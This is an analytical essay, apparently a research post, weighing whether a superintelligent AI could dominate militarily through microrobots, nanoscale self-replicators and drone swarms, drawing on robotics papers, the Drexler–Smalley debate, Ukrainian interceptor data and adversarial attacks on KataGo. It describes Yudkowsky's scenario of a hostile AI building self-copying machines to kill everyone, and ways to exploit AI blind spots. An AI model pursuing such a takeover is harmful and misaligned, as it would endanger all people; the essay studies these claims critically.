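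A superintelligence might recover much of this loss. It could estimate the wind noise from microphones too far away to hear the vehicle, then subtract that noise from the other readings. It might also notice that a supposed tank has left no tracks in the mud. But if a decoy gives every available sensor the same readings as a real tank, and nothing around it shows that it's fake, more thought won't help. The AI would have to send a drone to look from another angle.

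## What changes when the machines are insect-sized or nanoscale?

Small machines could be cheap, numerous and hard to see, which is the appeal of the mosquito-sized drones Aschenbrenner imagines. But scaling a machine down to half its length leaves it with a quarter of the surface and an eighth of the volume. A battery's energy depends on its volume and a solar cell's power on its surface, so shrinking a machine reduces the energy it can store faster than the energy it can collect.

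The table applies this to three cubes, assuming that a battery holding 500 watt-hours per litre fills each cube and that full sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre falls on one face. An antenna works best when it is at least a quarter of a wavelength long, so a small machine needs a high frequency. A narrow lens also gives a blurrier picture, because light spreads when it passes through a small opening.

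| Side of the cube | Energy in the battery | Sunlight on one face | Frequency that suits the antenna | Finest detail visible at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1,800 J | 0.1 W | 7.5 GHz | 0.7 mm |
| 0.1 mm | 0.0018 J | 10 µW | 750 GHz | 7 cm |
| 1 µm | 1.8 nJ | 1 nW | 75,000 GHz (infrared light) | 7 m |

The smallest cube is about the size of a bacterium, ten times too large to count as nanoscale (roughly 1 to 100 nanometres).

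### Four minutes in the air

The best battery-powered flier weighing less than a gram comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system*, describe a 984-milligram machine with a 6.8-centimetre wingspan that flew for more than 240 seconds. They say no battery-powered flier this light had managed sustained, stable flight before.

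The flier takes commands by Bluetooth and measures its height with an infrared beam. Its computer controls only height. A passive damper keeps it upright, and it slowly turns as it hovers. Just holding a set height raised its power use from about 400 to 634 milliwatts and cut its endurance to about 125 seconds.

The flier needs about 0.4 watts per gram, compared with 0.09 for the 1-kilogram quadcopter described earlier. Yet the same hover formula gives a minimum of about 10 milliwatts for a machine of this weight and span, so nearly all of the battery's power is wasted. The drive circuit alone loses more than half. A superintelligence might design a much better flier, but piloting the existing one better would save almost none of the wasted power.

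A robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) can also control its position, but it draws its power through a wire. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 1.29-gram machine, which carries motion and height sensors, an optical sensor that tracks the ground, and a small computer. Using only these, it hovered for ten seconds with a sideways error of about 2 centimetres.

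In another flight, the robot avoided obstacles and landed on a sunflower. A person steered it with a joystick, and a desktop computer did the calculations. Infobae's *El MIT crea el primer microrobot volador con sensores y computadora propios* (2026) nevertheless presents the landing as the work of a robot with its own sensors and computer.

The robot's wings use 2.04 watts and its electronics use 0.12 watts. The Chinese flier's battery holds enough energy to run the robot for about a minute, even ignoring the battery's weight. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that onboard power would add 1 to 1.5 grams and require a robot 15 to 35 percent larger.

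Keeping the robot stable took only a quarter of one processor core, but recognising a target takes far more computing. The Orin Nano board that other drones use for this can draw 25 watts, about 60 times as much as the entire Chinese flier. A fruit fly navigates with around 140,000 neurons, so physics allows much better computers at this size than engineers can build today.

Wind is another problem. The MIT robot reached 0.68 m/s in these tests, and the Chinese flier can climb at a little over 1 m/s. A light breeze of 3 m/s would carry away a machine limited to these speeds, whoever was steering it. Small fliers can cope with some wind. MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot that can fly* reports that an MIT robot completed ten somersaults in 11 seconds despite wind disturbances, but MIT's robots still depended on the laboratory's tracking cameras at that stage.

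No one has shown a mosquito-sized drone that could work on a battlefield. A mosquito weighs around 2 milligrams, while the controllable flier that Sui, Yue and colleagues describe in *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots* (2025) weighs 21 milligrams and measures 9.4 millimetres across. It has no battery, and heise online's *World's smallest untethered flying robot is just under one centimeter tall* reports that it can fly only inside a strong, changing magnetic field.

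Battery weight is one constraint on insect-sized fliers. According to *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle*, an earlier flier had a spare payload only a sixth as heavy as the smallest battery on sale, so its builders used solar cells instead. These needed light about three times as strong as sunlight, according to *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots*.

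### Swimming through tar

Smaller machines also have to move differently. The Reynolds number compares a moving object's inertia with the stickiness, or viscosity, of the fluid around it:

Re = ρvL / η

Here ρ is the fluid's density, v the object's speed, L its length and η the fluid's viscosity. The Reynolds number is about 500,000 for a 30-centimetre drone flying at 25 m/s, about 2,500 for Sui and colleagues' flier, and about 0.00001 for a swimming bacterium.

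When the Reynolds number is far below 1, a swimmer cannot coast. A bacterium that stops pushing comes to rest within less than the width of an atom. A swimmer that can only open and close a single hinge gets nowhere, because the closing stroke undoes the opening one, as the physicist Edward Purcell explained in 1977. Marc Miskin of the University of Pennsylvania compares pushing on water at this scale to pushing through tar.

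Miskin's group and engineers at the University of Michigan built a robot with no moving parts. *Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip 340 micrometres long, 50 thick and either 210 or 270 wide. Solar cells supply about 100 nanowatts of power. The robot passes a current through the liquid around it, and the moving ions drag the water along, which carries the robot with it. It therefore cannot work in dry air, and it stops in the dark.

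The robot can make simple decisions. Its memory holds about 500 bits, including a program of up to 32 instructions, and its sensor measures temperature to within 0.2 °C. In one experiment, the program made the robot travel in an arc when the water was getting colder and turn on the spot when it was getting warmer. This led it towards warmer water without further instructions.

A user can load a new program with flashes of light and use different passcodes to program different types of robot separately. The robots cannot communicate directly with one another. A robot reports a temperature by moving in a coded pattern, which a person or computer reads through a microscope.

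They are also very slow. Lassiter and colleagues measured speeds of 3 to 5 micrometres a second, at which a robot needs more than a minute to move its own length and about three days to cross a metre. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives a top speed of one body length a second, around 70 to 110 times faster. That announcement also covers a second paper, so the higher speed may come from propulsion tests without the full computer. Lassiter and colleagues mention earlier swimmers that reached nearly 1 millimetre a second.

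The announcement's price of a penny per robot is also optimistic for now. The preprint estimates less than a dollar each for the small batch the team bought, and one cent if a factory made them in bulk.

A group at Chemnitz University of Technology has built larger and faster robots, described in *Modular electronic microrobots with on board sensor-program steered locomotion* (Bandari, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They are light-powered cubes 1 millimetre across that move through a thin film of water on glass by releasing bubbles. When a cube entered a brightly lit patch, its 58-bit program switched to a different set of bubbles and the cube turned 90 degrees. Cubes with matching surface coatings could also dock and travel together.

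| Machine | Size | Power | Reported speed | What it senses and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 6.8 cm wingspan, 984 mg | Battery | Climbs at over 1 m/s | Senses and controls its height |
| Hsiao and colleagues | 1.29 g | Wire | 0.68 m/s | Senses its motion and height, holds position, follows a set path |
| Bandari and colleagues | 1 mm cube | Light | 0.8 mm/s | Senses bright light, changes direction |
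| Lassiter and colleagues | 0.34 mm long | Light | 3–5 µm/s | Senses temperature, switches between movements |

Many other microrobots have no computer and respond to an outside field. *Programmable collective behavior in dynamically self-assembled mobile microrobotic swarms* (2018) describes robots that form from magnetic particles in a rotating field and organise themselves through the forces between them. One field can move a whole group, but controlling each member separately is much harder. Bandari and colleagues write that such control "does not scale well with particle number".

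### Four days to drift a millimetre

A machine the size of a bacterium also has to cope with Brownian motion, the random movement that results when surrounding molecules keep hitting a small object unevenly. The Stokes–Einstein equation gives the diffusion coefficient D, which measures how quickly a sphere wanders:

D = k_B T / (3πηd)

k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature, η the viscosity and d the sphere's diameter. In three dimensions, the average squared distance from the starting point after a time t is 6Dt.

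A particle 1 micrometre across in water at 25 °C has a diffusion coefficient, D, of about 4.9 × 10⁻¹³ m²/s. Drifting 1 millimetre therefore takes about 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 4.9 × 10⁻¹³) = 340,000 seconds, or four days. The time grows with the square of the distance, so drifting 10 micrometres takes about half a minute and 1 centimetre takes more than a year. Smaller particles drift faster, and a 10-nanometre particle would cover 1 millimetre in about an hour.

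A motor helps, but the same collisions keep turning the machine. A sphere 1 micrometre across loses its heading in about a third of a second. If it swims at 10 micrometres a second, it travels only about 3 micrometres before it has to check its direction again.

Tad Hogg and Robert Freitas, who study future medical robots, estimated in 2010 that a hypothetical robot about 1 micrometre across could get several tens of picowatts from sugar and oxygen in the blood, a few thousand times less than the Penn robot's supply. *Chemical Power for Swarms of Microscopic Robots in Blood Vessels* (2023) points out that chemical power is available even where outside sources such as ultrasound may be too weak. It also notes that earlier studies considered only one or a few robots, but large numbers would compete for the same oxygen.

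Radio works poorly for machines this small, so Hogg and Freitas proposed using sound. They calculated in 2012 that such robots could exchange about 10,000 bits a second over about 100 micrometres. A message would have to be relayed about 10,000 times to travel one metre. If each relay had to receive a 100-bit message in full before passing it on, the message would take about 100 seconds to arrive. The robots could therefore coordinate quickly with their neighbours, but not with a controller a metre away.

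Hogg also compared several ways for a group of robots to find the source of a chemical. They could drift until they met it, follow the rising concentration, or signal the others with sound once the first ones arrived. All of these methods need only local information. More elaborate methods can find the source sooner, but they require more complicated robots and more energy.

### Machines that build machines

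The best-known argument about nanoscale machines is about using them to build things. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this idea, called molecular manufacturing, in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists usually mix molecules and let them collide at random. Drexler's machines would instead hold reactive molecules in exact positions and press them together, building products piece by piece.

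One nanoscale machine would be far too slow to make anything useful. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated in 2001 that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ atoms, the number in 12 grams of carbon. Drexler proposed having the machines build more machines. In his example, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one becomes about 69 billion in ten hours.

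Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this idea in his argument that a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines an AI that designs protein machinery and uses it to build tougher, bacteria-sized machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world, and act at a preset time. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound because he expects a real superintelligence to think of something at least as effective.

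Drexler no longer thinks that molecular manufacturing needs free-roaming machines that copy themselves. In 2004, he and Chris Phoenix argued that fixed factories could make products and more factories instead. Using fixed factories would make accidents less likely, but it doesn't rule out someone deliberately building the free-roaming kind.

### Fingers and enzymes

Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. He argued that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that the "fingers" needed to do this wouldn't all fit because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

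In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins in cells, already put molecules together precisely without them. Smalley answered that enzymes depend on water, so machines like them could not make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water and would position molecules mechanically to control which ones met. Smalley replied that pressing two molecules together doesn't ensure the reaction you want.

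Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because every living cell contains molecular machines that build things. But a ribosome makes soft chains of amino acids in water, which doesn't show that a machine could build diamond in a vacuum. Smalley's doubts about the chemistry of doing that remained unanswered. A 2006 review by the US National Academies concluded that no one could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become.

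In a 2000 paper, Freitas accepted that replicating machines might be possible and asked how fast they could spread. He assumed that converting living matter into machines takes about 100 megajoules per kilogram. A kilogram of machines that copied itself in Drexler's 1,000 seconds would then release 100 kilowatts of heat, as much as 50 electric kettles. Freitas estimated that machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to consume the living world. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

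Freitas's 20-month figure is for machines that consume nearly everything. It does not apply to Yudkowsky's machines, which would not have to do that and so could release far less heat in total.

### What happened in the laboratory

A computational physicist who reviewed the field in 2023 found a large gap between theory and experiment. Freitas and Ralph Merkle set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to build diamond-like structures by mechanical positioning. They hoped to have the basic methods working by 2023 and commercial factories by 2030. The project's listed publications all appear to be theoretical or computational.

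One study simulated a tool placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. When the tool pulled away, the atoms tended to come with it. With a germanium tip, the tool failed to leave them on the surface in four out of five simulations. In a later, more detailed simulation, the tool reportedly worked every time, which the reviewer found surprising.

The collaboration's only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface was so hard to image at the atomic scale that the team could not have checked whether it had placed an atom correctly. The team switched to silicon and flipped atoms back and forth with the tip of a microscope. The reviewer estimated that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if anyone could build them at all.

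Critics replied that this estimate was for human researchers, while Yudkowsky's claim is about a superintelligence. The review did assume no sudden explosion in machine intelligence. Its author asked what could count as evidence against Yudkowsky's claim if the physical difficulties did not. He also argued that an AI would still have to wait for equipment, samples and experiments. A commenter answered that a patient AI could run simulations lasting weeks or months.

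People also disagreed about how much the diamond machines matter. If they are only an illustration, ruling them out leaves the wider danger almost unchanged, since a superintelligence could use something else. But advocates chose the example because they thought it was among the clearest, so a commenter reasonably concluded that finding it impractical should lower confidence in the wider claim at least a little.

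A more recent preprint, *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), reports using designed molecules on a silicon surface to pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope's tip. The molecules also image the tip, which addresses the problem of not knowing its exact shape. This is progress in controlled chemistry, but removing single atoms is very far from building a machine, let alone one that copies itself.

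AI has made faster progress with proteins. In an early version of Yudkowsky's story, the AI's first technical step was to predict how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely did this for single proteins in 2020, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. So Yudkowsky was right that AI could solve the problem. But solving it has not led to a nanofactory, probably because predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a whole system of moving parts that works.

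### Rules instead of steering

Even if someone built Yudkowsky's machines, a distant mind could not steer each one the way it would fly a drone. A gram of machines, each 1 micrometre across and as dense as water, contains about a trillion of them. Correcting each one's heading three times a second would take three trillion bits a second, even at one bit per correction. That is about 4,500 times the capacity of the unjammed radio channel calculated earlier. The controller would also need to know where every machine was and which way it was pointing.

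A superintelligence could broadcast the same order to all the machines, as the Penn team does with light, or send different orders to a few types. Otherwise the machines would have to follow built-in rules based on what they detected nearby. Yudkowsky's scenario also uses a built-in rule, since the machines act at a preset time.

Unlike the swarm argument, the nanoscale threat depends on design and manufacture rather than fast control. Suppose people and a superintelligence each released a gram of identical machines with identical programs. The superintelligence's faster reactions would make almost no difference, because neither side could steer the individual machines. The fifth premise, that smaller machines widen the advantage of better control, therefore fails at this scale. If only the AI could build such machines, it might still have an enormous advantage, but drone races and swarm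 exercises are not evidence that it could build them.

A superintelligence could, however, write much better rules in advance. A machine about a micrometre across can carry elaborate rules, as bacteria do. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, or some 9 million bits, which is about 18,000 times the Penn robot's memory. Simple local rules can also produce useful group behaviour, as they did in Reynolds's simulated birds. *Modeling and Mathematical Analysis of Swarms of Microscopic Robots* (Galstyan, Hogg and Lerman, 2005) develops mathematics for predicting how a swarm's performance depends on what each robot can do. With such models, a superintelligence could compare vast numbers of possible rules before building anything.

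This reply is persuasive up to a point. If both sides had the same hardware, the side with the better program could win easily. But the rules would have to cover situations that the designer had never observed, and every copy would share the same mistakes. The planning software that relied on defenders that had already been shot down made that kind of mistake, and its designers found it by running more realistic simulations. For machines that no one has built, even a superintelligence would need experiments to find out which simulations were realistic.

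## What can the defending side do?

The drones that armies use today are large enough to detect, shoot down or catch in a net. Defences differ in range, cost and how many drones they can stop at once. Whether an AI would keep its advantage against them depends on how easily a swarm can overwhelm them, and on which side gains more as both drones and defences improve.

### Bullets, beams and nets

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile with nobody aiming it. An AI attacking such a ship would therefore gain little from quick reactions. The gun's limits are mechanical. It has to deal with drones one at a time, turning from each to the next. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it empties its magazine of about 1,550 rounds in about 20 seconds, and it protects the ship only over the last kilometre or two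 of an attacker's approach.

A laser can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling, but it has to hold its beam on each drone until it burns through. If that takes five seconds, and turning to the next drone takes one, a laser with a range of 2 km can destroy six drones approaching together at 50 m/s before the rest arrive. Fog and smoke weaken the beam.

High-power microwave weapons can stop many drones at once by sending out a strong pulse of radio energy that disrupts their electronics. The effects range from jamming a device to destroying its circuits, according to ASME's *High-Powered Microwaves Knock Drones from the Sky*. The pulse reaches everything inside the beam, but it weakens with the square of the distance, as a jammer's signal does, so these weapons have a short range. Metal shielding can also reduce the effect.

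In the best-known test, at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, in August 2025, the manufacturer Epirus (2025) claims that its Leonidas weapon disabled all 61 drones flown against it, including a final group of 49 with a single pulse. Only invited guests attended, and Epirus arranged the demonstration partly to give them a good view. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus' Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst*, Axios said it was the only news outlet invited.

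Overt Defense's *Epirus Leonidas System Disables 49-Drone Swarm in Successful Test* (2025) describes the 49 targets as small quadcopters similar to commercial ones. Epirus gave no distances. The test therefore suggests that one pulse can disable many ordinary drones flying close together, but it gives little evidence about shielded drones or a widely spread swarm. Earlier in the demonstration, two groups of three drones approached from opposite directions, and the weapon had to disable one group before turning to the other.

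Some defences work without shooting anything down. Nets over a road catch small drones before they reach the vehicles, and earth or concrete can absorb a small warhead. Spreading vehicles out reduces the number that one hit destroys, but makes them harder to supply and command. Decoys waste the attacker's weapons. If an army hides 10 real launchers among 30 convincing dummies, ten drones that each pick a different object at random will hit an average of 2.5 real launchers. A superintelligence would do no better unless its sensors could distinguish the launchers from the dummies.

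### Ukraine's interceptor drones

The largest combat record comes from Ukraine, where small interceptor drones chase Russia's long-range attack drones, mostly propeller-driven Shaheds of Iranian design, and ram them or explode nearby. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian Darknode unit's interceptor drones down first hundred Russian Shaheds*, reported one unit's first 100 interceptions in May 2025. By March 2026, interceptor drones accounted for one in three Russian aerial targets destroyed over Ukraine, according to air force figures in Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

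In February 2026, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. President Zelensky had earlier claimed a success rate of over 60 percent. The two rates may count different things, since on some sorties the pilot probably never finds the target.

These numbers come from one side in the war. Fakti.bg's *Atlantic Council* (2026) reports a much larger claim by Ukrainian units, that they had brought down over 400,000 Russian drones since the start of the year, but notes that no independent data support it. Most of those would have to be small front-line drones, because Russia launched only about 57,500 long-range ones between January and October, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*.

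People did most of the flying. A Ukrainian commander who uses the name Phoenix told Military Times that "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working". His unit most needed better radar. Front-line units received more than 1,500 interceptors a day in December and January, but flew only about 225 sorties a day in February. If both figures cover the same kinds of drone, something other than the supply of interceptors limited the defence, perhaps radar, trained crews or the winter weather. Good software could replace some of the crews, but it would still need radar to locate targets.

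Russia adapted by fitting some drones with infrared lights to blind the interceptors' pilots and by mixing in foam-and-plywood decoys, which made up about a third of its mass attacks. It also tracked its losses and bunched its attacks more tightly, so Ukraine needed more crews, according to Channel 24's *Дроны-перехватчики сбивают почти половину "Шахедов*. But in May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister said that the interceptors' success rate against Shaheds had doubled in four months, even though Russia was launching more of them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Shahed interception rate by interceptor drones doubles over past four months* (2026).

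Then Russia switched to faster engines. It launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports the military's own figure: Ukraine shot down nearly 60 percent of jet drones over three months, and fighter aircraft played a key role. An interceptor with a top speed of around 300 km/h cannot catch a faster drone from behind, however well its pilot flies. Ukraine has been testing new interceptors, and some have already shot down jet drones. Much of this contest has depended on hardware, and each side's lead has lasted only months.

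### When does the defence fail?

A defence fails if, for long enough, drones arrive faster than it can stop them. For example, a base might have four guns that each need 12 seconds per drone: six for a person to choose and confirm the target, and six for the gun to turn, fire and hit. Together they stop 20 drones a minute. The guns reach 3 kilometres and the drones fly at 50 m/s, so each drone is in range for one minute. The table shows what happens to 100 drones if the guns never miss or run out of ammunition. In the last column, software chooses the targets instantly, which doubles the rate to 40 a minute.

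| The 100 drones arrive over | Arrivals per minute | Get through, human-approved guns | Get through, automatic guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 minutes | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| One instant | all at once | 80 | 60 |

The human-approved guns can handle 20 drones a minute for as long as the ammunition lasts. At 25 a minute, the queue reaches 20 drones after four minutes, which is the most the guns can clear before the last one reaches its target. If the attack continued at that rate, five drones a minute would then get through. Guns that hit only half the time would fail at half these rates.

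The attacker can get 40 of its 100 drones through instead of none, without buying anything, by sending them over two minutes instead of four. The defender can cancel this gain by letting software choose the targets. If all the drones arrive at once, 60 get through even the automatic guns. A superintelligence aiming those guns could not eliminate the remaining six seconds, which the gun needs to turn and the shells need to reach the target.

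Earlier warning would help the defender more. A base that detected the attack ten minutes away could launch many interceptor drones at once, and would be limited by how many interceptors and crews were ready. Attackers that arrive in a tight bunch are also the best target for a microwave weapon. To avoid bunching, they would have to arrive at the same moment from many directions, which human planners could arrange with ordinary software. A superintelligence would have a bigger advantage if the plan had to change on the way, for instance because the defender had moved its guns.

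### What does it cost to stop a drone?

A defence that works can still be too expensive to keep using. The next table uses prices from Military Times, which puts a Shahed at as little as $35,000 and an interceptor drone at $3,000 to $5,000. It assumes that missiles never miss and that interceptor drones need 4.2 sorties per kill, as they did in February. It also assumes that every sortie uses up a drone, which probably overstates the cost.

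| Weapon | Price of one | Cost per Shahed destroyed | Compared with the Shahed's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 86 times |
| NASAMS missile | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 29 times |
| Interceptor drone | $4,000 | $16,800 | about half |

Even on that pessimistic assumption, the interceptor costs the defender less than the Shahed costs the attacker. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, quoted in UNIAN's *Украинские дроны P1-Sun перехватили более 3000 "Шахедов" с начала 2026 года* (2026), gave figures that favour Ukraine even more, with an average interceptor costing up to $3,000 and a Shahed up to $50,000. She also said that no country could make enough missiles to stop everything Russia launches, so missiles alone would fall short even if Ukraine could afford them.

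Against a swarm of small $500 drones, the same interceptors would cost the defender about 34 times what the drones cost the attacker, so guns, nets and microwaves make more sense. An American contract worth $43.6 million includes two newer Leonidas microwave systems, so each costs up to about $22 million, roughly the price of 5,400 interceptors. Each pulse costs very little, but the purchase pays off only if the enemy keeps sending drones within the weapon's short range.

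Comparing prices also leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A $1 million missile is worth firing at a $35,000 drone that is about to destroy a $20 million radar, as long as enough missiles remain for the next attack.

### Do bigger swarms favour attack or defence?

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, a study in *Security Studies*, uses research on radar and air defence to challenge many writers' assumption that drones favour the attacker. *Swords and Shields* argues that the effect of autonomy depends on which uses turn out to matter most, because swarms may overwhelm air defences but defenders can also use autonomous weapons.

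Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that adding more of the same weapons on both sides often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A small defending force cannot cover every approach, so the attacker can concentrate on a gap, but a large enough force leaves no gaps.

Their model of a ground invasion shows how this works. With the same numbers applied to drones, a site has ten approaches, each with room for at most 100 drones a side, and each defending drone can stop two attackers. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its drones evenly. The attacker packs as many drones as it can into a few approaches.

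| Drones on each side | Defenders on each approach | Approaches attacked | Attackers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

As both sides add drones in equal numbers, the attack gets stronger and then fails completely. This happens only if a full defence can stop a full attack at any one point. If stopping one attacker took four defending drones, close to Ukraine's ratio of sorties to kills in February, even 100 defenders on every approach would stop only 25 of 100 attackers massed on one approach. Adding more drones to both sides would then always help the attacker.

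Garfinkel and Dafoe expect more missiles to get through a defence as both sides build more. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting and the defender fires two at every missile, 9 of 100 missiles get through. If both sides have ten times as many, 90 get through. A defender can't fill the sky with interceptor missiles, because they would get in each other's way. Drones might manage it, since they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a later shift towards defence as swarms grow "plausible but far from certain". In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they write that growing swarms could at first help attackers who concentrate on poorly defended targets.

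Better control can change these results in either side's favor. In the case with 200 drones each, 120 attackers get through because the defender has only 20 drones on each of the two approaches under attack. If the defender learned of the attack in time to move half the drones from the other eight approaches, it would have 60 on each and stop every attacker. Superintelligence might help a defender work out sooner where the attack was heading, or help an attacker fake one convincingly enough to draw those drones to the wrong approaches.

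### Can a weaker opponent exploit a superhuman one?

A defender might also look for a blind spot in the AI itself. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that exploited one in the Go program KataGo. In Go, players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The opponent got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones.

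Even amateurs could beat this opponent, which had trained only against a fixed copy of KataGo. Its training used about 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it could look up the copy's response to any position. Giving KataGo more time per move reduced the problem but didn't solve it. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games. The player who learned to use the trick without a computer's help won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

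Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trap to its training. The original attacker then never won, but after further training it won 92 percent of games with a slight variation.
- Nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers produced a version that beat all the earlier ones. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of that version's computing, still won 81 percent of games. Its win rate fell to 4 percent when the program searched eight times as many positions, although a different attacker kept winning 42 percent even against a far deeper search.
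- A program built on a different kind of neural network, which had trained only against itself, lost 78 percent of its games to a similar trap. The usual kind of network was therefore not the cause of the weakness.

Training on known attacks worked well against those attacks, but failed against new versions that a person would have recognised as the same trick. Programs for other games have similar problems. *VGC-Bench* (2025) found that specially trained opponents beat the strongest Pokémon battle programs, which were not superhuman, almost every time, and that strong human players adapted after enough games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied a different kind of attack, which removes some of a program's possible moves, and found that programs for small card games did not recover even with much more training.

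Unlike a general intelligence, KataGo cannot learn during a match, so it can lose a hundred games to the same trap and fall for it again. A person who lost twice that way would start to avoid rings of stones, and a superintelligence should notice sooner. It could also find many of its weaknesses before the war by training opponents against itself. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an opponent is still looking for a weakness, which is roughly what a general intelligence would do anyway. The enemy would also find it hard to practise, because the AI would be in a guarded data centre and the enemy would have no copy of it to play thousands of games against.

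The small networks on the drones are much more like KataGo. They stay fixed during a flight, every drone may carry the same one, and the enemy can recover them from wrecks and take its time testing them. Ordinary engineers could plausibly find a pattern of paint or movement that fooled them. The superintelligence could retrain the networks, or give drones different networks so that no single trick worked on all of them. But it would first have to learn why its drones were missing, and drones that had lost their link would keep making the same mistake until they landed or crashed.

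## Has faster decision-making won wars so far?

When the same trick keeps defeating an army's drones, the army has to notice the losses, find the cause and change its orders. James Lacey thinks people will soon be too slow for this kind of work. In Small Wars Journal in August 2026, he predicts that any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on the loop, will lose. Two recent wars offer evidence on this question. The United States used AI to choose targets faster in Iran, and Russia and Ukraine have fought for years with large numbers of drones.

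### From dogfights to the "battlefield singularity"

The idea that the faster decider wins owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot. From the 1970s he described combat as a repeating cycle, called the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle sooner keeps changing the situation, so its opponent reacts to conditions that no longer exist. Boyd cared most about orientation, which means making sense of what you see, and a commander who gets this wrong only makes mistakes sooner by deciding faster.

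Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the classic case for faster decision-making. The French had at least as many tanks, many of them with thicker armour, but their orders travelled slowly and often arrived after the front had moved. France asked for an armistice within six weeks. This is a better test of command speed than the Gulf War of 1991 because the two armies had comparable equipment. However, the Germans also had stronger air support and took a risk in the Ardennes that succeeded. A year later, the same army used similar methods against the Soviet Union and surrounded whole Soviet armies, but it lost the war, largely because the Soviet Union had enough land, people and factories to survive the early defeats.

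In 2016, the Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui took the idea further, predicting that combat will speed up until it reaches a "singularity", where the human brain can no longer cope and has to leave most decisions to machines (quoted in Scharre). In a longer passage, quoted in *The Singularity Warfare* (Bariiev, 2025), Chen expects people to stay on the loop, mostly watching and occasionally intervening. His forecast is therefore milder than that of Lacey, who says that even this much supervision would be fatal.

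Lacey imagines a war that opens with software attacking computer networks within seconds. Thousands of swarms follow, each with thousands of drones. Some drones exist only to be shot down and report what hit them, and the next few million use that information. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 drones on the first of its ten targets, the software can reassign the other 9,000. The systems also reprogram themselves as they fight, and may be about ten times better by the end of the first day. People contribute a statement of the commander's intent, written before the war and perhaps tens of thousands of pages long.

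Lacey applies this only to the opening battles, and still expects soldiers to take the ground if those battles don't settle the war. That is a large concession, because an army that survives the opening with people still in its decision loop hasn't lost the war. Running out of drones is also quite likely in the war he describes. By his figures, Ukraine makes eight million drones a year, so two waves of two million would use up six months of its production.

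### How much of the time do people take?

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. If a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The same arithmetic applies to the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes, including 20 for human decisions. Removing the people leaves 80 minutes, so the chain becomes 1.25 times as fast. Searching, flying, reloading and fetching supplies take up those 80 minutes, and more intelligence in the decision step would not shorten them.

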